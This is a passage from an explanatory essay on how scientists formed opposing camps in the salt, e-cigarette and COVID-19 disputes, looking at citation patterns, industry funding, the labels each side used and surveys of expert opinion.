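Bruce Neal, who chaired the Australian division of the campaign group World Action on Salt and Health, makes the objection about quality in another of the commentaries, *The salt wars described but not explained*. Neal accepts that the two sides publish and cite antagonistically, but argues that it is difficult to know what this means without assessing the research they cited. If one side's studies were poor, competent scientists would have good reason to cite them less. Neal also points out that polarised views on climate change do not prove that the science is uncertain, and accuses the food industry of stirring up debate to protect its profits.

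O'Donnell and colleagues think the disagreement is narrower than either side's rhetoric suggests. They say that hardly anyone objects to bringing people who eat more than 5 grams of sodium a day down to between 3 and 5 grams, and that the controversy is over going below about 2.4 grams. They want guideline committees to exclude anyone who has advocated a position, or at least to have a majority of independent members. The stricter rule would keep out campaigners such as Neal, and presumably also O'Donnell and Mente, who co-wrote the best-known study suggesting that low intakes are risky.

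In the third commentary, *Salt and the assault of opinion on evidence*, Ioannidis (2016) asks whether such a rule would leave anyone to serve. He also reports that another leading scientist refused to comment on the analysis, called it "rubbish" and complained that it ignored the industry funding behind most of the research against salt reduction. Trinquart and colleagues did not measure funding, so their data cannot show whether the complaint was justified. If it was, industry money could explain some of the separation between the camps.

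In these commentaries, Neal questions the reasoning skills of the "non-believers", and Ioannidis writes of "believers" and "non-believers" while complaining that he hates to be either. But Trinquart and colleagues sorted reports by their conclusions, not by the labels applied to their authors, and they did not measure anyone's credence before and after reading a study. Their analysis is good evidence that the camps were separate, but it cannot show that a label separated them or made anyone less responsive to evidence. Industry funding, justified doubts about quality, self-citation and ordinary working relationships could all have contributed, and the analysis was not designed to separate their effects.

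### Has better measurement narrowed the dispute?

Much of the argument is about how to measure the sodium people eat. The sceptics' best-known evidence is *Urinary sodium and potassium excretion, mortality, and cardiovascular events* (2014), from the international PURE project. It estimated sodium intake from morning urine samples given by 101,945 people in 17 countries, and followed them for an average of 3.7 years. The paper reported the lowest risk of death and cardiovascular events among people with an estimated intake of 3 to 6 grams a day.

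A single urine sample mostly reflects what someone has eaten recently, so researchers use formulas to estimate a full day's sodium from it. Campbell, Whelton and colleagues (2023), in *It is strongly recommended to not conduct, fund, or publish research studies*, explain how these formulas can create a false J-curve. They include characteristics that also predict death, such as age, body mass and creatinine, a substance in urine that reflects muscle mass. A formula may therefore give frail people a low sodium estimate partly because they are frail, which makes low sodium look dangerous.

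A team that included Campbell had tested this on people who had collected all their urine for 24 hours on several occasions. The risk of death rose in a straight line with measured sodium, but followed a J-curve when the team used formula estimates instead. The formulas even predicted deaths when the team entered the same sodium value for everyone. One weakness is that the team applied formulas designed for morning samples to 24-hour urine.

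If a method tends to produce a J-curve whether or not low sodium is harmful, another J-curve from the same method has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change anyone's mind.

Studies with better measurements have tended to favour salt reduction. Harvard's *Less sodium, more potassium lowers risk of cardiovascular disease* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 10,000 healthy adults who each gave several 24-hour samples. Over nearly nine years, every extra gram of sodium a day went with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular disease, across intakes from about 2 to 6 grams. The analysis included about a tenth as many people as PURE and provides little evidence about intakes below 2 grams. It is also observational, so something else about people who eat a lot of salt could explain part of the difference. But Campbell, Whelton and colleagues report that in a meta-analysis of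 three randomised trials, including follow-up after they ended, cutting average intake from about 3.65 to 2.7 grams went with a 26% fall in cardiovascular disease.

Members of the two camps have also written a paper together. In *Sodium and health* (2020), Nancy Cook, Feng He and Graham MacGregor joined Niels Graudal, a critic of strict sodium targets. Feng He and MacGregor both belonged to groups that campaign for less salt. All four accepted that eating less sodium lowers blood pressure, especially in people whose blood pressure is high, and that very high intakes are harmful, but they disagreed about how low intake should be. They discussed a proposal by another group of sodium researchers to settle the question with a trial in prisons, where kitchens could control how much salt people ate, but noted the ethical problems of experimenting on prisoners.

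The remaining disagreement is mostly about that lower limit. According to the NHS's *Salt and cardiovascular disease*, a 2020 review by sceptics proposed keeping a population's average sodium intake below 5 grams a day instead of aiming for less than 2.3. *Pathophysiological Mechanisms and Clinical Controversies of Sodium-Induced Hypertension*, a June 2026 review, concludes that the J-curve is at least partly an artefact of poor measurement and of sick people eating less. It accepts the case for reducing excessive sodium but leaves open whether ever lower targets benefit everyone proportionately.

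Patients with heart failure may be an exception. *Effect of Sodium Restriction on Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients With Hypertension*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies published up to December 2025, found that in randomised trials, restricting sodium reduced deaths among people with high blood pressure. Among people with heart failure, the trial results tended towards harm, but the difference was not statistically significant. The observational studies in the analysis still linked low sodium with more deaths.

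Better measurement has therefore weakened the sceptics' main evidence and narrowed the question, but the camps remain. Campbell, Whelton and colleagues, writing on behalf of three health organisations and with the support of 21 others, asked journals to stop publishing studies that link disease to sodium estimates from single urine samples. The proposed rule applies to a method, whichever side its results favour, so it is much easier to defend than a rule against "non-believers". In practice, though, it would exclude much of one camp's evidence. Journals could instead publish such studies with a clear warning and let readers judge them.

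Researchers sometimes criticise ideas popular on their own side. Francesco Cappuccio is a prominent advocate of eating less salt, yet Fisher and Cappuccio (2026), in *Lower-sodium salt substitutes*, question whether governments should promote nationwide use of salt substitutes, which replace some of the sodium with potassium. They have grounds for caution, because the evidence that substitutes prevent deaths comes mostly from one large Chinese trial, according to *Comparative effects of salt substitutes on blood pressure, cardiovascular events and mortality* (2026).

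Complaints about citation have continued. In *Dietary sodium reduction* (May 2026), Campbell, Guichon and Cappuccio accused three sceptical scientists of "selective citation" for relying on single urine samples and leaving out stronger studies. Their scientific objections are good, but their letter has only five references. One is the article they were criticising, and Campbell or Cappuccio co-wrote each of the other four.

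## How did camps affect funding and careers in e-cigarette research?

In the salt dispute, people suspected that industry money kept the camps apart, but nobody had measured its effect. In the e-cigarette dispute, several teams have recorded researchers' ties to companies and their conclusions. Younger scientists in the field have also described pressure to pick a side.

### A movement against smoking divides

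E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that users inhale. Some health researchers and campaigners see them as a tool for harm reduction, a way to help smokers switch to something less dangerous. Others want strict regulation because they fear that vaping will addict teenagers who would never have smoked, make smoking look normal again, or give tobacco companies, which now make e-cigarettes too, a way back into health policy.

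Many of these people had spent decades fighting the tobacco industry together. From 1994 to 2006, Philip Morris USA ran a plan called Project Sunrise to weaken the anti-tobacco movement by exploiting its differences of opinion (Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues, 2019, *E-Cigarettes*). The movement later split over e-cigarettes, and in 2014 rival groups sent the head of the WHO opposing letters about how to regulate them. A charity representative told Weishaar's team that the issue had broken up professional friendships.

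The cruder labels are "industry shill" for a researcher with company ties and "prohibitionist" for someone who wants tight restrictions. Politer descriptions can be just as partisan. *Are We Seeing Early Signs of Common Ground in US Tobacco Control?*, from Filter, an outlet that favours harm reduction, contrasts "abstinence-based" organisations with "harm reductionists" and others who make "evidence-based arguments". Stanton Glantz, a retired professor of medicine who opposes e-cigarettes, calls harm reduction an "ideology" in *Members of the scientific network used to promote "tobacco harm reduction"...*. Some researchers object even to milder names. In 2021, 15 past presidents of the field's main professional society called for a more balanced view of vaping. Thirteen researchers replied by asking academics to stop describing scientists as "opponents" or "supporters", according to Planet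 of the Vapes' *Asking For Balance* (2022).

### How far apart were the camps?

Weishaar and colleagues compared how divided people felt with what their organisations wanted. They interviewed 18 people from Scottish and other British health bodies, who described the debate as "quite polarized" and "a bit tribal". They also examined what 90 health organisations told the Scottish authorities before a 2016 law.

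| Proposal | In favour | No clear position | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sales to under-18s | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Restrict advertising | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Ban vaping in public places | 60% | 28% | 12% |

Only 11 organisations opposed the most divisive proposal. The interviews also suggested that everyone thought e-cigarettes were less harmful than ordinary cigarettes. Yet one public health professional could not remember anyone attempting a joint statement.

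These figures probably understate the division among researchers. More than half of the organisations were local bodies, and most took part at only one stage of the process, whereas interviewees blamed much of the hostility on a few prominent individuals. It is also easier to agree that children should not buy e-cigarettes than to agree on whether adults should use them.

*Evidence use in E-cigarettes debates* (Katherine Smith, Ikegwuonu and colleagues, 2021) used the same project's interviews, along with some from industry, and found a large middle ground. At one end were people who wanted little regulation, many of whom had a financial interest in e-cigarettes, and at the other were a few who thought nicotine addiction was wrong in itself. Most people were somewhere between, and worried about things that research could settle, such as whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke. One health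 body had wanted strong regulation because of that worry, but its representative said it had relaxed its position after several years of British data showed no such problem.

One interviewee pointed out that people may exaggerate their own moderation. Some interviewees admitted looking for evidence to support a position they had already taken. But those who wanted to stay in the middle found it difficult because others assigned them to a side. An interviewee from the National Health Service was reluctant to ask an academic for advice because it would look like joining that academic's camp. This fear of being labelled could keep evidence from reaching an official, even one who would have judged it fairly.

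### Pressure on younger researchers

Being put in the wrong camp is riskier for researchers without permanent jobs or grants of their own. In *Caught in the middle*, Lucherini reports on a one-day meeting in Edinburgh in 2016 for early-career e-cigarette researchers from across the United Kingdom. Their views varied, but they said that senior academics and the media had placed them in camps. Some felt that peer reviewers had used reviews to express opinions about e-cigarettes instead of assessing the research.

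The field is small, so Lucherini protected participants' identities by combining their experiences into semi-fictional stories. In one, a senior colleague takes a researcher aside after a conference talk and offers friendly advice to place their conclusions in a particular camp. The researcher is still forming an opinion but feels pressed to change their interpretation. In another, journalists and campaigners strip the caveats from a researcher's findings and assign the researcher to a side, and the researcher decides to keep a low profile.

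In *Polarization Within the Field of Tobacco and Nicotine Science...* (Carroll, Denlinger-Apte and colleagues, 2020), nine American and Canadian scientists warned that trainees may inherit one side of the debate or feel pressure to join it, and that mentors, journals and professional organisations can reinforce this. They wrote from their own experience, which they acknowledged did not represent every trainee's.

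The commentary led the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco (SRNT) to hold a listening session with ten trainees in November 2024. An outside facilitator ran it, and board members stayed away so that the trainees could speak freely. According to SRNT's (2025) report, the trainees feared that being on the "wrong side" would hurt their chances of getting grants, and hostile emails on the society's mailing list intimidated them. They also said that a senior researcher had berated a trainee at a poster session over a position on harm reduction. The trainee left in tears and considered giving up the research. Everyone on the call nodded at the story, which the facilitator compared to an urban legend about what might happen to any of them.

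These accounts are consistent across eight years and more than one country, but none is a survey, and people with bad experiences were probably more likely to come forward. They also don't show that a funder rejected anyone for belonging to the wrong camp. The trainees may overestimate the danger, as partisans and psychologists did in the studies of what people expect to lose by changing their minds. But their fear still changes what the field publishes when it leads them to avoid a topic or soften a conclusion. And a trainee who publicly takes a side before forming an opinion has a position to defend when new results arrive.

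### Who had industry support?

*Influence of Disclosed and Undisclosed Funding Sources in Tobacco Harm Reduction Discourse* (Vassey, Hendlin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 826 publications on tobacco harm reduction from 1992 to 2016. It looked for disclosed and undisclosed support from tobacco, e-cigarette and pharmaceutical companies, and mapped co-authorships.

Vassey and colleagues found that 284 of the 1,405 authors they studied (20%) had industry support. These authors had a median of four publications, twice as many as the other authors, and five collaborators, 1.25 times as many. They were also more likely to connect authors who had not worked together. Undisclosed funding was most strongly associated with support from the e-cigarette industry. The researchers concluded that industry-supported authors had more influence on the debate.

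"Influence" here means a central position in a network of co-authors. The study did not measure whether these authors changed anyone's mind. Someone who publishes more will usually have more collaborators, and companies may prefer to support scientists who are already prominent. The 284 also include people supported by pharmaceutical companies, some of which sell nicotine patches and gum that compete with e-cigarettes. Glantz suspects that the pattern has become stronger since 2016, because in 2017 Philip Morris created a foundation that funds research in this area.

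### Does the money change the conclusions?

Researchers with company ties reach more favourable conclusions about e-cigarettes. Martínez, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes*, examined 404 publications published by August 2014. They found ties to tobacco, e-cigarette or pharmaceutical companies in 57% of the favourable publications and 8% of the unfavourable ones. After they adjusted for topic, year and region, publications with ties were 2.23 times as likely to be favourable.

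But when they separated the types of company, only pharmaceutical ties were associated with conclusions favourable to e-cigarettes. If authors were serving their sponsors, we would expect the opposite, since drug companies sold products that competed with e-cigarettes. Perhaps these companies tended to support specialists in helping people quit smoking, who welcomed any new method. Only 12 publications had tobacco industry ties, too few to judge their effect with much confidence.

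A later study, *The fallacy of science is science* (Vidaña-Perez, Reynales-Shigematsu and colleagues, 2022), found a much stronger association with tobacco money. It classified 697 articles published between mid-2017 and early 2020 as positive or negative towards vaping. Its percentages imply the following figures.

| Conflict of interest reported | Articles | Positive towards vaping |
|---|---|---|
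| None | 609 | 14% |
| Tobacco or vaping industry | 23 | 83% |
| Pharmaceutical industry | 44 | 32% |
| Other | 21 | 24% |

The paper describes articles with tobacco ties as having a "29 times higher probability" of a positive result, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of about 30. The probability was roughly six times higher, which is still a very large difference, although it depends on only 23 articles. The researchers had no neutral category, so they had to count every cautious or mixed article as positive or negative.

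Company money is unlikely to explain the whole camp, since 83 of the 121 positive articles reported no conflict of interest. Some of those authors may have had undisclosed ties, but concealment would have to be widespread to account for most of the 83. Interests can also come from outside industry. Vidaña-Perez and colleagues declared no conflict, but their grant came from The Union, a health organisation that works on tobacco control.

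Neither study can show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions, because a company can choose to fund scientists who already agree with it. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half of them favourable to e-cigarettes, and each publishes two papers a year. A company gives grants to 20 of the favourable researchers, who then publish four papers a year each. Without anyone changing their mind, the field now produces 140 favourable papers a year and 100 unfavourable ones. All the industry-funded papers are favourable, compared with 38% of the rest.

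Some researchers with industry funding say that their convictions came first. In the competing-interests statement of *Retailers' knowledge of tobacco harm reduction...*, a group at the University of Alberta said it wanted to encourage harm reduction and called it "naive" to think funding mattered more than ethical beliefs. It then disclosed an unrestricted grant from a smokeless tobacco company. This is the group's own account of its motives, but it is a plausible example of a company funding researchers who already supported harm reduction.

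Money can also shape results directly. Martínez and colleagues point out that tobacco companies hid damaging data and distorted findings about second-hand smoke in the 1970s. Both processes probably occur in e-cigarette research. Measuring how much each contributes would require comparing scientists' conclusions before and after their first company grant.

### Did industry money divide the health authorities?

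Marissa Smith, Baxter and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the sources of evidence in e-cigarette policy recommendations*, collected 15 documents published between 2014 and 2019 by the WHO and by health bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia. British bodies generally encouraged smokers to switch to e-cigarettes, while the others were more cautious. The documents make it possible to check whether British bodies relied more on industry-linked research, as they should have if that research had produced the split between governments.

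The documents cited 1,700 sources, including 1,081 journal articles from 1998 to 2018 that the researchers could check for conflicts of interest. About 12% declared ties to pharmaceutical companies, 7% to e-cigarette companies and 3% to tobacco companies. Another 27% had no conflict-of-interest statement.

The researchers then looked at sources that appeared in more than one document. Declared conflicts were more common among those cited by the WHO and the US Food and Drug Administration (52%) than among those cited in two early Public Health England documents that favoured e-cigarettes (31%). This is the opposite of what the simple explanation predicts. But these percentages combine ties to all types of company, and a tie to a maker of nicotine patches might push an author in a different direction from a tie to a tobacco company.

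Authorities also read the same research differently. Public Health England cited a review by Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues as showing that e-cigarettes help people quit. Welsh and Australian bodies thought they probably do, but had little confidence in the findings. The US Surgeon General's report, which cited the same review, concluded that most of the evidence did not support recommending e-cigarettes for quitting.

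Marissa Smith and colleagues conclude that the authorities drew on similar evidence but adopted different policies. This somewhat overstates the similarity, since 89% of the sources appeared in only one document, and more than half of all the sources were in the Surgeon General's report. But the authorities also interpreted one review differently, which suggests that they also differed in how much proof they required, or in how they weighed the interests of adult smokers against those of teenagers. They don't seem to have explicitly considered funding. Of the 53 most widely shared sources, 13 had declared conflicts of interest, and none of the documents openly took this into account when using them.

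### When is "industry-funded" a reason not to read a study?

*Hidden flaws in e-cigarette industry-funded studies* argues that many studies funded by tobacco and e-cigarette companies look sound at first glance, and gives examples in which flawed methods led to misleading conclusions that suited the industry. If so, readers can learn something from the label "industry-funded" that they might miss in the paper itself.

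Some journals and conferences go further and exclude industry research altogether. The nicotine researcher Arielle Selya objects to this in *The State of Academic Research on Nicotine, Part 1*, arguing that full disclosure and scepticism about the merits of each study are enough. Disclosure alone does little to protect readers who cannot spot a study's flaws, but exclusion also removes studies that go against their sponsor's interests, which are especially convincing. Four of the 23 articles with tobacco or vaping industry ties in Vidaña-Perez and colleagues' sample were negative towards vaping.

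A better option for clinical trials is to include them regardless of who funded them, then check whether the industry-funded ones change the conclusions. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, did this in the November 2025 edition of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*. Its conclusions stayed the same when the reviewers left out studies funded by the tobacco or vaping industry, so a reader who distrusts those studies can ignore them and still accept the result. This check works only if researchers disclose their funding honestly.

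Knowing who funds an author matters most for opinion pieces, because they offer no data to reanalyse and readers have to rely more on the author's judgement. Of the publications that Martínez and colleagues examined, 59% contained no empirical data. These were the least likely to include a disclosure, which was missing from 16 of the 25 editorials and all 42 news articles.

### How much do the camps agree now?

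The evidence that e-cigarettes help smokers quit is now fairly consistent. According to the Cochrane reviewers, a 2024 overview found that most systematic reviews of trials had reached conclusions similar to theirs. Two other reviews found that e-cigarettes containing nicotine worked better than nicotine replacement products such as patches, and one estimated that they raised the chance of quitting by 58%. Six of the Cochrane reviewers had also written studies included in the review, although they took no part in deciding whether to include those studies or in assessing them for bias.

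Some prominent critics of the industry accept much of this. In *Nicotine's new frontier* (2025), Gan Quan, a senior official at the health organisation Vital Strategies, wrote that health guidelines around the world list vaping as one of the most effective ways to quit smoking. Gan objects to the marketing of disposable e-cigarettes on TikTok, their spread among people who have never smoked, and the industry's use of harm-reduction language.

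Trials of quitting cannot settle those objections because they study only smokers. Two researchers could accept every result in the Cochrane review and still disagree about whether shops should sell flavoured e-cigarettes, if one expects more teenagers to start vaping than the other does, or cares more about those who start. But growing agreement about quitting has not ended the hostility. In late 2024, when most reviews of the trials already agreed, the trainees said they were afraid to speak.

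## What happened when COVID-19 experts were sorted into two camps?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists could choose their own camp by signing one of two public statements issued in October 2020, whereas colleagues and journalists often assigned researchers to camps in the e-cigarette dispute.

### Two plans for the same virus

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician at Harvard, Sunetra Gupta, an epidemiologist at Oxford, and Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist at Stanford, wrote the *Great Barrington Declaration* (2020) at a small conference in Massachusetts. The American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian think tank, hosted the conference. The three argued that lockdowns were causing missed cancer screenings, fewer childhood vaccinations and worse mental health, and that poorer people were suffering most.

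They proposed "Focused Protection" instead. Schools and restaurants would open, and people at low risk would go back to normal life at once and build up immunity by catching the virus. Meanwhile, society would protect the old and the sick. For example, nursing homes would use staff who were already immune, and retired people would have groceries delivered.

Alwan, Burgess and colleagues replied later that month in the *Lancet* with *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*. It became known as the John Snow Memorandum, after the doctor who persuaded London's authorities to remove the handle of a water pump during a cholera outbreak in 1854. They called the idea of letting the virus spread among low-risk people "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence" (text reproduced by the Global Sepsis Alliance). They wanted governments to reduce infections to a low level and then contain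 outbreaks by testing, tracing and isolating people.

Both sides soon acquired cruder names. Critics described the Great Barrington Declaration as a plan to "let it rip", and AIER called the declaration's opponents in the White House the "lockdown faction". Neither name was quite fair. The declaration included measures to protect the vulnerable, though they were sketchy. The John Snow Memorandum acknowledged that lockdowns had done harm and aimed to prevent more of them, and Pimenta, who signed it, called lockdowns a last resort.

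By November 2021, about 15,000 medical and public health scientists, 45,000 medical practitioners and 811,000 members of the public had signed the declaration, according to its website. The memorandum had 4,200 signatories. Signing either document meant endorsing its factual claims, forecasts and values together, so the lists of signatories don't show which of these had persuaded people to sign.

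### Facts, forecasts and values

The authors of the two documents made different claims about three factual questions.

| Question | Declaration | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| How deadly is the virus? | Over a thousand times more dangerous to the old and infirm than to the young | Several times as deadly as seasonal flu |
| Does infection give lasting immunity? | Enough for every population to reach herd immunity eventually, with or without a vaccine | No evidence that it does |
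| Can society shield the vulnerable? | Yes, public health professionals know how | No, they are up to 30% of the population in some regions |

The two claims about deaths do not conflict, because one compares age groups and the other gives an average. A disease can be very dangerous to old people, mild in most children and worse than flu overall.

The claims about immunity did conflict, and later evidence mostly favoured the memorandum. The declaration defined herd immunity as the point at which the rate of new infections is stable. Francis Collins directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 2020. He explained in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Interview of Francis Collins, M.D* (2024) that herd immunity had been very difficult to achieve because immunity waned and the virus changed. But infection protected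 people fairly well against severe illness, so the memorandum was too pessimistic if read to mean that infection gave no useful protection.

How well shielding would work was probably the crux, the question whose answer would have changed most people's view of the plan. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 20,000 are vulnerable. The virus kills 5% of the vulnerable people it infects and 0.05% of the others. If 60% of the others are infected, 24 of them die. If shielding limits infections to 5% of the vulnerable, 50 of them die, for a total of 74 deaths. If 30% of the vulnerable are infected, 300 die, for a total of 324. Two experts could agree on everything else and still disagree about the declaration because one expected shielding to be less effective.

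The timing of a vaccine mattered too. Avoiding infection for a few months saves many lives if a vaccine is about to arrive, but may only postpone deaths if none is coming. Hulme wrote in *COVID-19* that he signed the declaration partly because he believed vaccines would arrive too late to prevent enormous harm. The memorandum said they were expected within months, and Britain and the United States authorised the first ones that December. Those authorisations gave anyone who had signed for Hulme's reason grounds to reconsider. The declaration's website lets people withdraw their signatures, but its running total doesn't show how many have.

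Other disagreements were about values, such as how many weeks of school are worth giving up to prevent one death, and no study of the virus could have settled them. At a public meeting in July 2023, Collins said that public health officials attach "infinite value" to saving a life from the disease and "zero value" to disrupting people's lives, damaging the economy or keeping children out of school. He later told the subcommittee that he was describing his own role in the spring of 2020, and was "unapologetic" about it because others in government were responsible for schools and the economy.

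### "Three fringe epidemiologists"

On 8 October 2020, Collins emailed Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, and two other officials about the declaration. He called it a proposal from "three fringe epidemiologists who met with the Secretary", meaning the health secretary, Alex Azar. He wanted a "quick and devastating published takedown of its premises" and asked whether one was under way.

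Collins gave the subcommittee several reasons. He thought the plan would kill tens of thousands of people and contained no workable way to protect the old. It had also reached a cabinet member within 24 hours, before scientists could debate it, and he feared it might quickly become national policy. He said that offering it for scientific discussion would have been fine. He denied telling anyone at the NIH to write a rebuttal.

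These are good reasons for a fast public reply, and Collins did ask for an attack on the premises, but they don't justify calling the authors fringe. When the subcommittee's staff asked about the word, he answered, "I meant their proposal was fringe", but in the email it describes the people. He also based one of his reasons on his recollection that 30 or 40% of those who had died were under 65, when the true figure for the United States in 2020 was about 20%.

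AIER obtained more of the emails through a freedom of information request. By its account, Fauci replied that night with a critical article from *Wired*, and the next day with an opinion piece from *The Nation* mainly about Kulldorff. Collins then told Fauci that he had called the authors "fringe" in the *Washington Post*. In November an aide sent Fauci seven opinion pieces and articles from the popular press. AIER presents this as a campaign by officials who had no interest in the science. AIER is not a neutral source, since it hosted the declaration, but its account suggests that Fauci was more focused on gathering arguments for a public dispute than on weighing the evidence.

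The label reached more people than the emails did. A scientist who privately doubted lockdowns could read in a newspaper that the head of the NIH considered such views fringe, and might reasonably have worried about the next grant application. But in AIER's account of the emails, nobody discusses withholding a grant.

### Were the declaration's supporters really fringe?

John Ioannidis, the Stanford epidemiologist who complained about "believers" and "non-believers" in the salt dispute, tried to test the label. In *Citation impact and social media visibility* (2022), he compared the 47 original signatories of the Great Barrington Declaration with 34 signatories of the John Snow Memorandum. He counted scientists as top-cited if they were in the top 2% of their field or the top 100,000 in all of science.

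| | Declaration | Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Top-cited over their career | 20 (43%) | 11 (32%) |
| Top-cited in 2019 | 19 (40%) | 14 (41%) |
| Top-cited on either measure | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had a personal Twitter account in April 2021 | 19 (40%) | 34 (100%) |
| Had more than 50,000 followers | 3 (6%) | 10 (29%) |
| Median number of followers | 0 | 31,600 |

Ioannidis concluded that the declaration was "clearly not a fringe minority report", and that its opponents' strong presence on Twitter may have made the opposing view look dominant. He wrote that the declaration had a modestly higher share of top-cited scientists. That is true only for career citations, and none of the citation differences was statistically significant.

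The main criticism of Ioannidis's analysis is that it didn't measure what experts think. *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, points out that such a measure is needed to find out whether a view is in the minority among experts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 leading experts reject a plan and 100 support it. Each side could still find 20 eminent people to sign its statement, and the two lists would look equally distinguished. Ioannidis himself noted that the vast majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither document. The declaration's top-cited signatories also included a philosopher and a geographer, whose citations are weak evidence of their knowledge of epidemics.

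Critics also objected to his use of the "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's Twitter following with the following that their citations would predict. Orac (2022), in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian*, complained that the index began as satire and that neither Ioannidis nor the reviewers seemed to realise it. The formula is

K = followers / (43.3 × C^0.32)

where C is the number of times other papers have cited the scientist. A score above 5 supposedly indicates too much social media and too little science.

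The published scores are also wrong. They match the formula only if C is the scientist's H-index instead of their total citations. The H-index is a much smaller number (an H-index of 62 means that 62 of someone's papers have at least 62 citations each). Kulldorff had 58,800 followers and 14,081 citations, which gives a score of about 64, but the paper lists 363. For the 13 people with the most followers, the scores should run from about 64 to 521 instead of from 363 to 2,569. The corrected scores are all still far above 5, so the mistake does not affect the finding that the memorandum's signatories had many more followers. But the paper does not test whether those followers changed anyone's impression of the debate. The memorandum might have looked dominant because more experts agreed with it.

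Ioannidis said that he had signed neither document and had friends among the signatories of both. Two days before the declaration, in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020), he had argued that the number of signatories should not decide scientific truth. His sympathies were still fairly clear. In the 2022 paper, he accused some of the memorandum's signatories of contributing to the "vilification" of the declaration. Respectful Insolence's *John Ioannidis attacks The BMJ as biased about COVID-19 in a preprint* (2024), a hostile account, concedes that he refused to sign but argues that he had favoured natural herd immunity since early in the pandemic. The post about the Kardashian index called him a "backer" of the declaration, placing him in a camp even though he had not signed.

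### "Conspiracy theory"

Scientists had already used a harsher label in the argument over where the virus came from. In February 2020, 27 of them published a letter in the *Lancet* to "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Peter Daszak, who helped organise the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a research group that had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. The journal did not publish a fuller statement of his interests until June 2021.

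"Not natural" could mean, among other things, that someone engineered the virus or that a researcher caught an unmodified bat virus and carried it out of the laboratory. Evidence against one possibility need not count against the other. Suppose a virologist assigns a 70% probability to natural spread from animals, 15% to an engineered virus and 15% to an accident with an unmodified one. If the genome then rules out engineering and is equally likely under the other two explanations, the virologist should raise the probability of natural spread to 82% and of an accident to 18%. A reader who had labeled both laboratory explanations a "conspiracy theory" would probably dismiss them together.

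Something like this seems to have happened at the NIH. In March 2020, five scientists argued in *Nature Medicine* that nobody had constructed the virus in a laboratory, and said they found no laboratory scenario plausible. On 16 April, Collins sent Fauci and others a link to a news story about the outbreak starting in a Wuhan laboratory and asked whether the NIH could help "put down this very destructive conspiracy". He had hoped the *Nature Medicine* article would settle the matter but thought few people had seen it. But *Assessment of the Dissemination of COVID-19–Related Articles Across Social Media* found that a letter making the same case had received more online attention than any other COVID-19 article.

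Collins told the subcommittee that he had been thinking only of an engineered virus and now regretted the word "conspiracy". When asked whether a laboratory accident was a conspiracy theory, he replied, "Not at this point." He also agreed that the origin was still unsettled.

According to U.S. Right to Know's *Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci emailed about whether NIH funded Wuhan lab*, the *Nature Medicine* article's lead authors had told Collins and Fauci on 31 January and 2 February that parts of the genome looked engineered. The authors say that new data, including related viruses found in pangolins, changed their minds. Their critics suspect pressure from the officials who funded their field. Either could explain the quick reversal, but the published article gave readers little idea of how uncertain its authors had recently been.

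Official opinion became more open over time. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable. By early 2025, American intelligence agencies were split. The FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, the last two with low confidence, while others leaned towards natural spread. In June 2025, an advisory group to the WHO found that most of the available evidence favoured an animal source, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary records.

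### Was the early dismissal reasonable?

Defenders of the early dismissal can point out that SARS, a closely related disease, came from animals, and that rumours of a bioweapon were spreading in early 2020 without good evidence. The scientists who signed the *Lancet* letter wanted to support Chinese colleagues whose data everyone needed. Collins thought that claims of an engineered virus were confusing and harmful. Most experts still consider a natural origin more likely, so leaning that way in 2020 was not foolish.

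A scientist can think an explanation unlikely without calling it a conspiracy theory. The label implies that anyone who investigates the explanation is a crank, which may discourage the people best able to test it. Ebright (2024), a molecular biologist who favours a laboratory origin, told a Senate committee that Wuhan had the world's largest collection of SARS-related bat viruses, and that specialists had warned in 2015 and 2017 about its research. Those were reasons to investigate in early 2020, even for someone who thought an accident improbable. When the WHO sent a team to China in early 2021, Daszak was its only American member.

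Showing that the label delayed an answer is much harder. The Chinese government controlled the laboratory records, the market and the early patients' samples, and might have refused access even if Western scientists had discussed the possibilities politely. The label could therefore have held back open discussion outside China for a year without keeping scientists from any decisive evidence.

### What experts said anonymously

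For four years, both sides made claims about what most experts believed without measuring it. Medical Brief reports that John Halstead, a political philosopher who was making a documentary about the pandemic's origin, noticed this and proposed a survey to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) invited 1,138 experts, mainly virologists and epidemiologists, to take the survey for *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, and received usable answers from 168 in 47 countries. The answers were anonymous even to the researchers.

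On average, the experts gave a natural origin a probability of 77% and a research-related accident 21%. The median for a natural origin was 90%, and a quarter of the experts put it above 95%. The average was lower than the median because one expert in five gave at least a 50% chance to something other than a natural origin. Virologists averaged 82% and epidemiologists 72%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 12% thought no more research was needed, while 51% saw major gaps.

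People on social media called the survey both "an important global survey" and a "fake study". Its weakest point is that 85% of those invited did not take part, although Wain-Hobson says in *Specialist Opinion* that such a low response rate is apparently not unusual. Experts with strong views may have been more eager to respond, or more afraid of responding. The researchers also excluded countries classed as "not free" by Freedom House, which rates political freedom. This protected respondents from retaliation but left out every scientist in China.

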